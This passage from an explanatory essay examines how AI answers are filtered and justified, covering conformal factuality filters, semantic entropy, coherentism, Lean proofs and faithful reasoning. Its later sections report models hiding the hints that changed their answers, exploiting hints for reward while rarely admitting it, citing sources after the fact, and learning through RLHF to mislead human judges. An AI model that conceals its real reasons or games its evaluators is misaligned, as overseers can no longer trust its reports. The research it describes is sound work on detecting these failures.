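The guarantee applies to the long run of similar questions, not to the chance that one particular answer is correct. Suppose two-thirds of the questions concern common drugs and a third concern rare ones. A gate that gives error-free answers to 95% of the questions about common drugs and 50% of those about rare drugs meets an 80% target overall. The company can truthfully advertise 80%, but someone who asks about a rare drug has an even chance of reading something false.

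In *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) adapt the guarantee to the kind of question. If a strict target would delete most of an answer, their method keeps more of the text and gives a weaker guarantee, perhaps 70% when another answer gets 90%. They also train the scoring function so that the filter deletes fewer true claims. They tested the methods on biographies and medical questions.

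A user who sees the weaker figure at least knows to be careful. But the designer has to decide which features of a question matter, and a guarantee for drug questions can still average over common and rare drugs. This is the generality problem that Conee and Feldman raised against reliabilism. The designer can't solve it by making the groups ever smaller, because each group needs enough labelled answers.

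### Empty answers and changed conditions

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as correct under the conformal guarantee. A gate with a 90% target could therefore empty 60 of every 100 answers, leave an error in 10 of the other 40, and still meet its target. Users would then find an error in 25% of the non-empty answers they receive.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, examined this problem in systems that receive reference documents with the question. They assumed that retrieval always worked and supplied a suitable document every time. They used biographies, mathematics problems and Google questions again, mostly with open models of between 135 million and 117 billion parameters, and measured the filtered answers in several ways:

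| Measure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| Empirical factuality | Answers with no false claims left, including empty ones |
| Non-empty rate | Answers with at least one claim left |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Non-empty answers with no false claims left |
| Power | The share of true claims that the filter keeps |
| Sufficient correctness | Answers with enough correct information to settle the question |
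| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, but only for answers that had enough before filtering |

If a filter reduced the ibuprofen answer to sentence (a), the result would be non-empty and entirely factual. But it would fail on sufficient correctness, because the user asked whether the two drugs can be taken together, not what ibuprofen is.

At high targets, filtering kept few of the true claims with every kind of score tested, and often left answers empty or too thin to be useful. With a 95% target, conditional sufficient correctness was often higher than sufficient correctness, especially on the mathematics and Google questions. This means that some of the answers lacked the necessary information before filtering, and a filter can't add it because it only deletes claims.

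Chen and colleagues also found that models gave more useful scores when they stated a number than when they replied yes or no, and that averaging five replies helped. Asking a model to reason step by step first made no consistent difference. Larger scoring models weren't reliably better either, as the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the one with 32 billion.

Small programs that estimate whether the document entails a claim did as well as or better than the language models' stated confidence. The paper reports that the language models used more than 100 times as much computation. Its estimates for a single call imply about 29 times as much for gpt-oss-20b and 67 times as much for Qwen3-8B, though both figures would exceed 100 if the language model scored each claim five times.

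The guarantee could fail when the calibration answers differed from the answers being tested. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues set the threshold using GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, then applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. Factuality fell below the target, especially at high targets and on the mathematics problems. Some of the entailment scores still met the target but kept far fewer true claims, and their advantage was inconsistent across other models. Companies change their models often, and each change could invalidate the old threshold until people label a new set of answers.

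In a harsher experiment, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano wrote these "distractors", and the researchers kept only those the model judged it might have produced itself. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of distractors rose. Setting a very high target raised it again but also removed most of the true claims.

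They then added distractors to the calibration answers as well. With 25% distractors in the test answers and only 10% in the calibration answers, the filter still fell far short of its target. When the calibration share was at least as high as the test share, factuality recovered, but far more answers came out empty. A designer who expects deception can therefore keep the promised error rate, as long as they don't underestimate how much deception there will be.

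The distractor tests don't show how often the guarantee fails in ordinary use, because the researchers chose falsehoods for their plausibility. The mismatch between models is more worrying because it is a more ordinary problem. Both experiments used gpt-5-nano to judge which claims were true, with a check against human labels.

### Is a high probability a justification?

Suppose these practical problems were solved, and 99% of the claims to which a model assigned 99% confidence were true. Allowing the model to state every such claim would still raise a puzzle that the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961).

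A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. The claim "Ticket 1 will lose" is 99.9% likely, so a gate with a 99% threshold passes it. The gate also passes the same claim about every other ticket. Together these claims entail that no ticket will win, which contradicts the fact that one will. This is called the lottery paradox. Anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction has to give up either the rule that high probability is enough for accepting a claim or, as Kyburg did, the principle that someone who accepts several claims should accept them all together.

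Testing claims one at a time in effect follows Kyburg's view, but users may still put the claims together. Suppose one in 1,000 people who took ibuprofen with lisinopril for a week suffered kidney damage. The claim "This won't harm your kidneys" would be 99.9% likely to be true for each user, so the gate would let the model say it to all 1,000, and one of them would be harmed. The model should state the risk instead, but a gate that checks only probability wouldn't require it to.

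Many people also feel that the odds alone don't entitle anyone to say "Your ticket lost." Someone who has read the winning number in a newspaper may say it, even if newspapers misprint more than one number in 1,000. If this is right, justification requires some connection to the fact, which the newspaper provides and the odds don't. A simple reliabilist has trouble explaining the difference, because assuming that a ticket lost is a very reliable method.

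A confidence score can hide the reason for the confidence. A model may be 98% confident that lisinopril doesn't interact with an obscure drug because it learned from a study of the two, or only because most pairs of drugs don't interact. A pharmacist would reassure a patient based on the study, but would want to look up the pair if the model were relying only on the general pattern.

Defenders of confidence gates can reply that institutions often act on error rates. A laboratory reports a blood test result because the method is accurate, without a separate argument for each patient. But the test result depends on something in that patient's blood, while a guess from the odds would be the same whatever the facts about the particular ticket or drug.

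### Many likely claims make an unlikely answer

David Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) describes an author who has checked every statement in a book and has good reason to believe each one. Because past books have contained mistakes, the author writes in the preface that this one surely does too. That seems reasonable, but the author now believes every statement in the book and also that at least one is false.

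Unlike a ticket holder who knows only the odds, this author has real evidence for each statement. The problem would therefore remain even if a gate demanded evidence as well as a high probability. An answer of 20 claims, each 95% likely and independent of the others, is entirely true with probability

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

For a 95% chance that all 20 are true, each claim would have to reach

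$$0.95^{1/20} \approx 0.997$$

which is about 99.7%.

Claims in a real answer are rarely independent. If the model has mistaken one drug for another, many of its claims will be false at once. The chance that all 20 are true can therefore be well above 36%, up to 95% if the claims are either all true or all false. A designer who can't measure these relationships can require a 99.75% chance that each claim is true. The chance of any error is then at most 5%, the sum of the 20 individual chances of error, however the claims are related.

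A conformal filter doesn't need this arithmetic, because its guarantee applies to the whole answer. Mohri and Hashimoto guarantee that all remaining claims are true in at least 1 − α of cases, and each lowest safe threshold is calculated from all the claims in a calibration answer. This is a good reply to the preface paradox as an objection to gates.

The drawback is that the gate deletes so much text. An answer with one high-scoring false claim is unsafe at any threshold below that score, and longer answers give the model more chances to write such a claim. For the biographies, meeting a target of 80% meant deleting around half of the claims, and one biography in five could still contain an error. Mohri and Hashimoto also proved a version of their result for a weaker guarantee, such as that nine-tenths of the remaining claims are true, but found that it brought only small gains.

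The same arithmetic applies to anyone who asks more than one question. If a user reads 20 answers, each with a 95% chance of being free of errors, the chance that all 20 are free of errors is again about 36%, assuming that errors are independent. A hospital whose staff read thousands of answers a week should expect some errors under any reasonable target.

Controlling the error of the whole answer doesn't resolve the lottery paradox. A filter can control that error even when its scores are random, so the connection between a claim and the facts has to come from the score. If the score measures whether the lisinopril leaflet entails a claim, a reassurance based only on the odds should score low because the leaflet doesn't support it. The labelled answers then determine how strong the entailment must be for the filter to keep a claim.

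## Can a model's claims justify one another?

A gate that has no document to check claims against can check them against the model's other output. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter did this simply, by counting how often a claim reappeared in further answers. The philosophical case for such gates comes from coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Claims can fit together loosely, by merely agreeing, or tightly, when one follows from another. Agreement alone protects against error much less than it seems to.

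### Asking the question again

A model that makes up an answer will often make up a different one next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that sometimes named the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar-sounding wrong one, although the question never changed. They call wrong and arbitrary answers of this kind confabulations, and they detect them with a score called semantic entropy. The software works as follows:

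1. It puts the same question to the model ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. It sorts the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.
3. It estimates the probability p of each group c, either from the token probabilities or from the share of answers in the group.
4. It computes the entropy of the groups:

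$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

The score is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.3 if all ten have different meanings. Ordinary entropy counts differences in wording as uncertainty, even when the meaning is the same.

For a longer text, the software first splits the text into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. With invented counts, the ibuprofen answer might come out like this:

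| Sentence | Ten new answers | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Ibuprofen is a painkiller | All ten agree | 0 |
| (b) It can weaken lisinopril | Nine agree, one says it has no effect | 0.33 |
| (c) This happens in 23% of people | Four say 23%, three 15%, two 30%, one 10% | 1.28 |
| (d) Your reading may be higher this week | Seven agree, three expect no change | 0.61 |

A gate that blocked scores above 1 would remove the invented percentage and keep the rest.

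Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, it ranks the correct one as safer 79% of the time. The rate is 69% for ordinary entropy, 70% for asking the model whether its answer is true, and 50% for guessing. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples. It can fail when answers are grouped too strictly. In one case, "1 October 1998" and "1998" were put in separate groups, so the method flagged a correct answer about the launch of a television service.

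### Errors that the model repeats

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time, and Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from what they aim to detect. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of a model asked what a third divided by a half is. The model took "a third" to mean 3, divided it by 0.5 and answered 6 every time. The correct answer is two-thirds, but the semantic entropy was 0, the safest possible score. Sentence (c) would get the same score if the model always repeated the 23%.

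Smaller models often repeat the same false answer. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) asked LLaMA3-8B the same set of questions ten times and found that about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in every run. They then trained models to vary their wording, hoping that doubtful answers would vary in meaning too. For Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, the chance that the detection method rated a correct answer as safer than an incorrect one rose from 73% to 84%. Ordinary extra training raised it to 80%, so the varied wording accounts for only about 4 of the 11 percentage points gained.

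In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions on which all of a model's answers agreed. In some sets of questions, nearly half of those answers were wrong. The researchers propose judging answers by the model's raw scores instead of the probabilities computed from them, because converting scores to probabilities discards information about how strongly training supports an answer. With this method, a correct answer was rated safer than an incorrect one 59% to 67% of the time on these questions. That is better than chance, but a system that used the method to decide which claims to withhold would still make many mistakes.

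A model can be more consistent than another without being more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses data from 53 participants in a graduate course, who collected 50 answers to each of many hard questions. On four-option science questions, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 agreed with itself more than the smaller gpt-4.1-mini did, but was no more accurate. When at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions and saw the same pattern.

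Newer models get more questions right, so an answer that a model gives repeatedly is, on average, more likely to be correct. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models gave the same answer all five times on 92% to 97% of the questions in a law school admission test. They made few errors, but they repeated those errors in all five answers, so agreement did not help find them.

Asking several models is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer,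 the models a company would be most likely to combine.

### What a second answer adds

A small calculation explains why agreement is sometimes strong evidence and sometimes none. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true before the model answers. If it is true, an answer asserts it with probability 0.8, and if it is false, with probability 0.4. After one answer that asserts the claim, the probability that it is true is

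$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.67$$

If a second, independent answer also asserts it, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^2}{0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.4^2} = 0.80$$

Ten independent answers would raise the probability that the claim is true to 99.9%. But if the second answer copies the first, it would repeat the claim whether or not the claim was true, so the probability stays at 67%.

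Some systems check a model's answer against near-copies of that answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines a shortcut in which software reads the model's provisional answer several times during one line of reasoning and stops the reasoning once the answer settles. The readings share most of their reasoning, and therefore its errors.

The calculation requires that, once we know whether a claim is true, one answer does not help predict the next. Sampling answers separately does not guarantee this, because the probability of 0.4 for false claims can arise in two ways. The model might assert each false claim in four out of ten answers, or it might assert four out of ten false claims every time and never assert the other six. If it also asserts eight out of ten true claims every time and never the other two, then asking again about a claim adds no more evidence than copying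 the first answer.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Fifteen open models gave 2.5 million answers. The random part of the error was independent from one answer to the next, but most of the error was common to all the answers that a model gave to a question. If ρ is the common share of the variation in error across questions, N answers are worth

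$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The typical value of ρ was 0.906, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.1. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. When the models saw each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, the spread of answers fell by 93%, but the common error hardly changed. A gate that measured agreement would have scored the revised answers as much safer.

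The models were fairly small and were making numerical guesses, so the figure of 1.1 won't apply to other tasks. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) calls agreement "graded evidence, not certification". A conformal filter that uses agreement as its score treats agreement this way.

### A coherent set of claims can be false

Coherentists require more than consistency. Laurence BonJour argued in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that a coherent system of beliefs must be free of contradictions, contain many beliefs that support one another by inference, and leave few facts unexplained. By this standard, the 23% in sentence (c) is suspect even though it contradicts nothing, because no other sentence in the answer supports it.

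A model could fix that by inventing a trial in which 46 of 200 patients had higher readings. The figure would then follow from the trial, which would make the answer more coherent, but the answer would contain two inventions instead of one. This is a version of an old objection to coherentism, that a novel can be coherent and still be fiction. The objection is especially strong for language models because they can write consistent fiction on request.

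BonJour answered that a justified system of beliefs must also take in observations, meaning beliefs that arise without our choosing them, as perceptions do. If the system remains coherent for a long time while observations keep arriving, he argued, the best explanation is that it is roughly true. A novel receives no such input. For a model, the counterpart might be a steady supply of new documents and measurements that its claims have to fit. Critics can reply that the documents then provide the justification, and coherence only spreads it from one claim to another. BonJour later abandoned coherentism for a form of foundationalism.

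Another defence compares beliefs with witnesses. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story, we tend to believe it, even though we wouldn't have believed any one of them alone. In *Against Coherence* (2005), Erik Olsson stresses that this works only if the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility alone. If a model is 60% likely to assert a claim whether or not the claim is true, its answers provide no evidence for the claim. A claim that was 50% likely to be true remains 50% likely, however many answers agree.

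Olsson also proved that even when both conditions hold, no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had proved a similar result in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Suppose three independent sources each assert one of three claims. Let x be the probability that a source asserts a false claim divided by the probability that it asserts a true one, so that x is 0.5 in the example above. If aᵢ is the initial probability that exactly i of the claims are false, then the probability that all three are true, given the sources' assertions, is

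$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3}$$

The table applies this formula to two sets of claims with invented initial probabilities.

| Set | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true if x = 0.5 | All true if x = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

Set A is more likely to be entirely true if the sources are weak, but set B is more likely to be if they are good. A coherence score that depends only on the claims ranks the two sets the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that some pairs of sets can't be ranked by coherence at all.

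A coherentist can reply that these results leave out people's beliefs about their sources, which are also part of the system. If we know that the second answer copied the first, treating it as fresh confirmation conflicts with that belief, so the whole system doesn't support raising the probability to 0.80. The proofs also don't show that coherence is worthless, since independent agreement did raise the probability of the claim in the example.

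This is a reasonable defence of coherentism as a theory about people, who usually know something about where their information comes from. It is little help for a gate that checks only the text of an answer. The gate's designer would have to add information about how often the model repeats its mistakes, which they could get only by testing the model against known answers. Incoherence is easier for a gate to use, because two contradictory claims can't both be true. That is good reason to withhold at least one of them, whatever their source.

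### When one step depends on another

Claims are connected more firmly when one is deduced from another than when they merely agree. A filter that judges claims separately can delete a claim that another depends on, as Rubin-Toles and colleagues show with a problem about points on a straight line. The model's solution gave two expressions for the slope and then set them equal. The filter deleted the second expression but kept the step that used it, so the reader could not see where the equation came from.

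They propose a stricter standard called coherent factuality. An answer that consists of the claims y₁, y₂ and so on meets it if, for every claim yᵢ,

$$y_i \text{ is deducible from } (y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1}),\ X,\ C_{\text{true}}$$

where X is the question and C_true is a body of accepted knowledge. They leave "deducible" undefined because it depends on the audience. A mathematician may see immediately why a step follows when a schoolchild needs three more lines. The guarantee is therefore relative to the people who label the examples.

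To apply the standard, they have GPT-4o draw a "deducibility graph", a diagram with a point for each claim and an arrow from each claim to those that rely on it. In the ibuprofen answer, arrows would run from (b) to both (c) and (d). An arrow shows only that one claim uses another. Sentence (b) gives no support to the number in (c), so the filter still needs a score for each claim. It works in four steps:

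1. The software gives each claim a risk score, which is higher the less often the claim recurs in five alternative answers.
2. For every possible risk limit, it keeps the claims within the limit and then deletes any that rely on a missing claim. This produces a series of "subgraphs", from an empty answer to the complete one.
3. On a set of calibration answers, people find the lowest risk limit at which a subgraph contains a false or unsupported step. Conformal prediction turns these results into a single limit.
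4. For a new answer, the gate shows the largest subgraph within that limit.

If (b) fails, the filter also removes (d), even if (d)'s own risk score is low. A filter without the graph might keep (d), and the user would read "So your blood pressure may read higher than usual" with no reason before it.

A simpler approach is to run the ordinary filter and then remove any steps left without support. Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried this and found that it often exceeded the accuracy the user had asked for, so it deleted more than necessary.

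On competition mathematics problems, the subgraph filter kept about 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality and nearly 90% of them at 85%. The paper's abstract gives the 80% figure as "80% or more", while its results section gives it as "close to 80%". The ordinary filter fell short of its targets when held to coherent factuality, the stricter standard.

The coherent outputs were also more useful as a starting point. At a 95% target, when the researchers gave the coherent steps back to the model and asked it to fill the gaps, its error rate fell from 28% to 10%, compared with 26% when they used steps from the ordinary filter. Without this extra round, many answers stayed incomplete, and only 64% of the error-free outputs at the 90% target contained a correct final answer.

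The method suits arguments better than collections of facts. When the researchers tried it on biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained circles, because the facts of a person's life mostly don't follow from one another. The risk scores are based on agreement between answers, so a mistake that the model repeats will get a low risk score. A model can also reason correctly from a mistake, as the one that took "a third" to mean 3 did.

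In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) extend the approach to scientific text. As the model writes, their system checks each step against physical laws and the steps that have already passed. If a step fails, the system returns to the last sound point and tries another continuation. On physics problems, they report 91.7% "scientific validity", compared with 76.8% for GPT-4 alone, and kept 80% of the claims at a 90% target. Only 50.1% of the final answers were correct, so most of the reasoning could pass the checks even when the answer was wrong.

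These results need independent confirmation. The paper reuses much of the wording of the work it extends, including the account of the failed test on biographies, and some of its figures conflict. For example, it gives GPT-4's accuracy on the physics problems as 43.5% in one place and 45.8% in another.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a gate can use a mechanical proof check instead of relying on anyone's sense of what is deducible. Lean is a programming language in which an author writes a statement and its proof, and a program checks that every step obeys fixed logical rules. An author can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", which Lean reports. When OpenAI published proofs of ten long-standing problems in August 2026, the files contained no "sorry", according to Quartz (2026).

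A much larger release followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. A company representative said about half of the results had appeared without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites the website Retraction Watch.

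The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. The news accounts don't mention whether the three had Lean proofs. Lean should catch a sign error that invalidates an argument, because the next step would no longer follow.

Lean greatly reduces the work of checking a proof. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Once a proof has passed Lean, an expert does not have to read every step to know that it is valid, but must still read the formal statement and its definitions to know what it proves.

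It can be hard to tell what a formal proof establishes. In the proof assistant Lean, the natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0 and 2 − 3 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n. The proof is valid, but anyone who assumes ordinary subtraction will misunderstand what it proves. A research theorem may rest on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in one of them can replace a famous problem with an easy one that has the same name.

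Somebody therefore has to vouch for the translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's staff helped to formalise the proofs of the ten results in August and took responsibility for their correctness. A designer could automate part of this by having a second model translate the formal statement back into English and comparing the translation with the original problem. But if both models misread the problem in the same way, the translation will match the original despite the error. A safer check would be for two people to formalise the problem separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent.

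A proof can also be valid without being new, important or readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of the October manuscripts unintelligible. If that result had a Lean proof, the colleague could still believe it because the checker is reliable, much as people trust a calculator. His belief would be justified in Goldman's sense, but he couldn't explain to a student why the theorem is true.

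Proof can do less outside mathematics, because it shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Lean could check that (d) follows from (b), given the further premise that blood pressure may rise when lisinopril works less well. It can't establish that ibuprofen weakens lisinopril, because that requires measurements on patients. If someone entered the 23% figure as a premise, Lean would accept it and anything that follows from it.

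## Must the justification a model gives be its real reason?

A stated reason or citation is called faithful if it produced the model's answer. A valid proof stays valid even if its author first believed the theorem because of a dream, but most justifications are less conclusive, so it can matter whether they are faithful.

### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Suppose two pharmacists have read a leaflet warning that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril. One believes the warning because of the leaflet. The other thinks all pills interfere with one another and would have believed it without the leaflet. If a customer asks for a reason, both will point to the leaflet, and both will have given good advice. But if the next customer asks about two drugs that don't interact, only the pharmacist who relies on leaflets is likely to be right.

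In *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, Silva distinguishes having justification to believe something from having a justified belief. Both pharmacists have justification to believe the warning. On the usual view, only the pharmacist who relied on the leaflet has a justified belief, because a justified belief must be based on a good reason, a requirement Silva challenges.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a case from Keith Lehrer (1971) that divides philosophers. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer reads tarot-like cards, trusts them completely and concludes that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated argument for the same conclusion and sees that it is sound, but without the cards his emotions would stop him from accepting the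 conclusion. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Goldman disagreed because a belief based solely on the cards seemed unjustified to him, whatever arguments the lawyer also had.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a reason the real one. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) lists one account that appeals to what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs. A language model can write a defence of almost anything, so this account would make nearly every stated reason a real one. On another account, a belief is based on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason. Engineers can test something similar by removing a document and checking whether the model still makes the claim.

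People use a model's justification to judge the system as well as the answer. If the model picks an answer first and then writes a justification to fit, a good justification is weak evidence that its later answers will be right. A designer whose gate had to approve only one answer might not care whether the justification was the model's real reason.

### Citations added to fit the answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, apply the distinction to systems that fetch documents and cite them. They count a citation as faithful if the document was among those fetched, it supports the statement, and it affected what the model wrote. A citation that meets only the first two conditions is correct but unfaithful. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write this from memory and then cite a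 fetched page that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

The researchers tested for this with Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model received a question and five Wikipedia passages and wrote a cited answer. The researchers then added a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. They reasoned that a model that cites a passage just because it contains the right words is probably looking for support for an answer it has already reached.

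| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
| --- | --- |
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract overstates the result by presenting the 57% as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. That figure is the rate at which the model cited passages that the researchers had altered to attract citations. A relevant passage about penguins may also offer some real support once it contains the right name. The 12% for random passages is cleaner evidence that matching words can attract a citation. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model, and that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model produces its answer.

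Some systems aren't designed to produce faithful citations. In the five-step gate described earlier, for example, software looks for supporting passages after the model has drafted its answer, so a citation shows where to find support but not where the claim came from. Such a citation is still useful to a reader who opens the page, but it is misleading if the reader concludes that the model answers from documents and will therefore do well on the next question. The Twin Worlds method gives better evidence of whether a model answers from documents, because it replaces real names with invented ones to test whether the answer depends on the passages.

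### Reasoning that omits what changed the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering a question. This reasoning can leave out the decisive reason for the answer, as Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023. They added misleading features to the input, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the correct options. These features swayed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

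Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer models trained to reason at length. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), the researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Rewarding correct answers in training raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

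Young repeated the test on 12 open models, most of them newer, with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. A hint counted as influencing the model if the model changed its answer to that option. Excluding hints that only reordered the options, this happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

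| Hint | Acknowledged |
| --- | --- |
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models weren't reliably more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study, but this doesn't show that the model improved. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient, and the provider may have updated the model.

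The method of judging also makes a large difference. Young's other method first searched the reasoning for telltale words and asked a panel of models only about the remaining cases. It found acknowledgement in 97.3% of the cases with the professor, while Claude found it in 53.9%. The results probably differ because the reasoning often mentions the professor's opinion and then presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. Whether that counts as giving the real reason depends partly on the definition.

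The user may never see the acknowledgement, because it may appear only in the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched for telltale words in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the final answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its final answers, although 93.0% of its reasoning texts contained a telltale word.

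These figures are approximate because the list included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear without referring to a hint. The prompt also asked the models to select one option, so a brief final answer may have omitted every reason, not just the embarrassing one. Still, a gate that checks only the final answer would have missed most of the hints.

Planted hints are artificial, but similar influences are common in real conversations. Someone might ask about ibuprofen and add that their brother-in-law, a doctor, says it is fine. The model could agree because of the brother-in-law's opinion but justify its answer with a paragraph about low doses. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on test questions without planted hints. One sign of this is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory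 questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

### The "can't answer" circuit

Researchers can also look for the causes of an answer inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and altered some to see how the output changed.

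By default, a question activates a group of features that leads the model to reply that it can't answer. Familiar names activate "known answer" features, which suppress this default. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model replied "basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the default stayed on and the model declined to answer. But when they artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

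The same failure can occur without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one that he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model couldn't recall his papers.

This could explain why a model writes (c), the claim that the interaction affects 23% of people. Ibuprofen and lisinopril are both familiar names, so a question about the percentage might suppress the default even though the model doesn't know the figure. If the user then asked for a justification, the model might describe a clinical trial. A faithful answer would be that it recognized the drug names, which no gate should accept as support for a percentage.

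The evidence is limited because Haiku is an old model and the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other models may decline or answer for different reasons.

The study also contains an example of a harmless unfaithful explanation. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That wasn't how it had found the answer, but anyone can use the explanation to confirm that 95 is right.

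### What happens when a model is rewarded for convincing a checker

Developers often train language models using people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually a second program, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. But a wrong answer can also get a high rating if it looks right.

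Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these the training encouraged. In one task, a small model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and ten programming students to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes per program. The researchers trained the story model with two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers.

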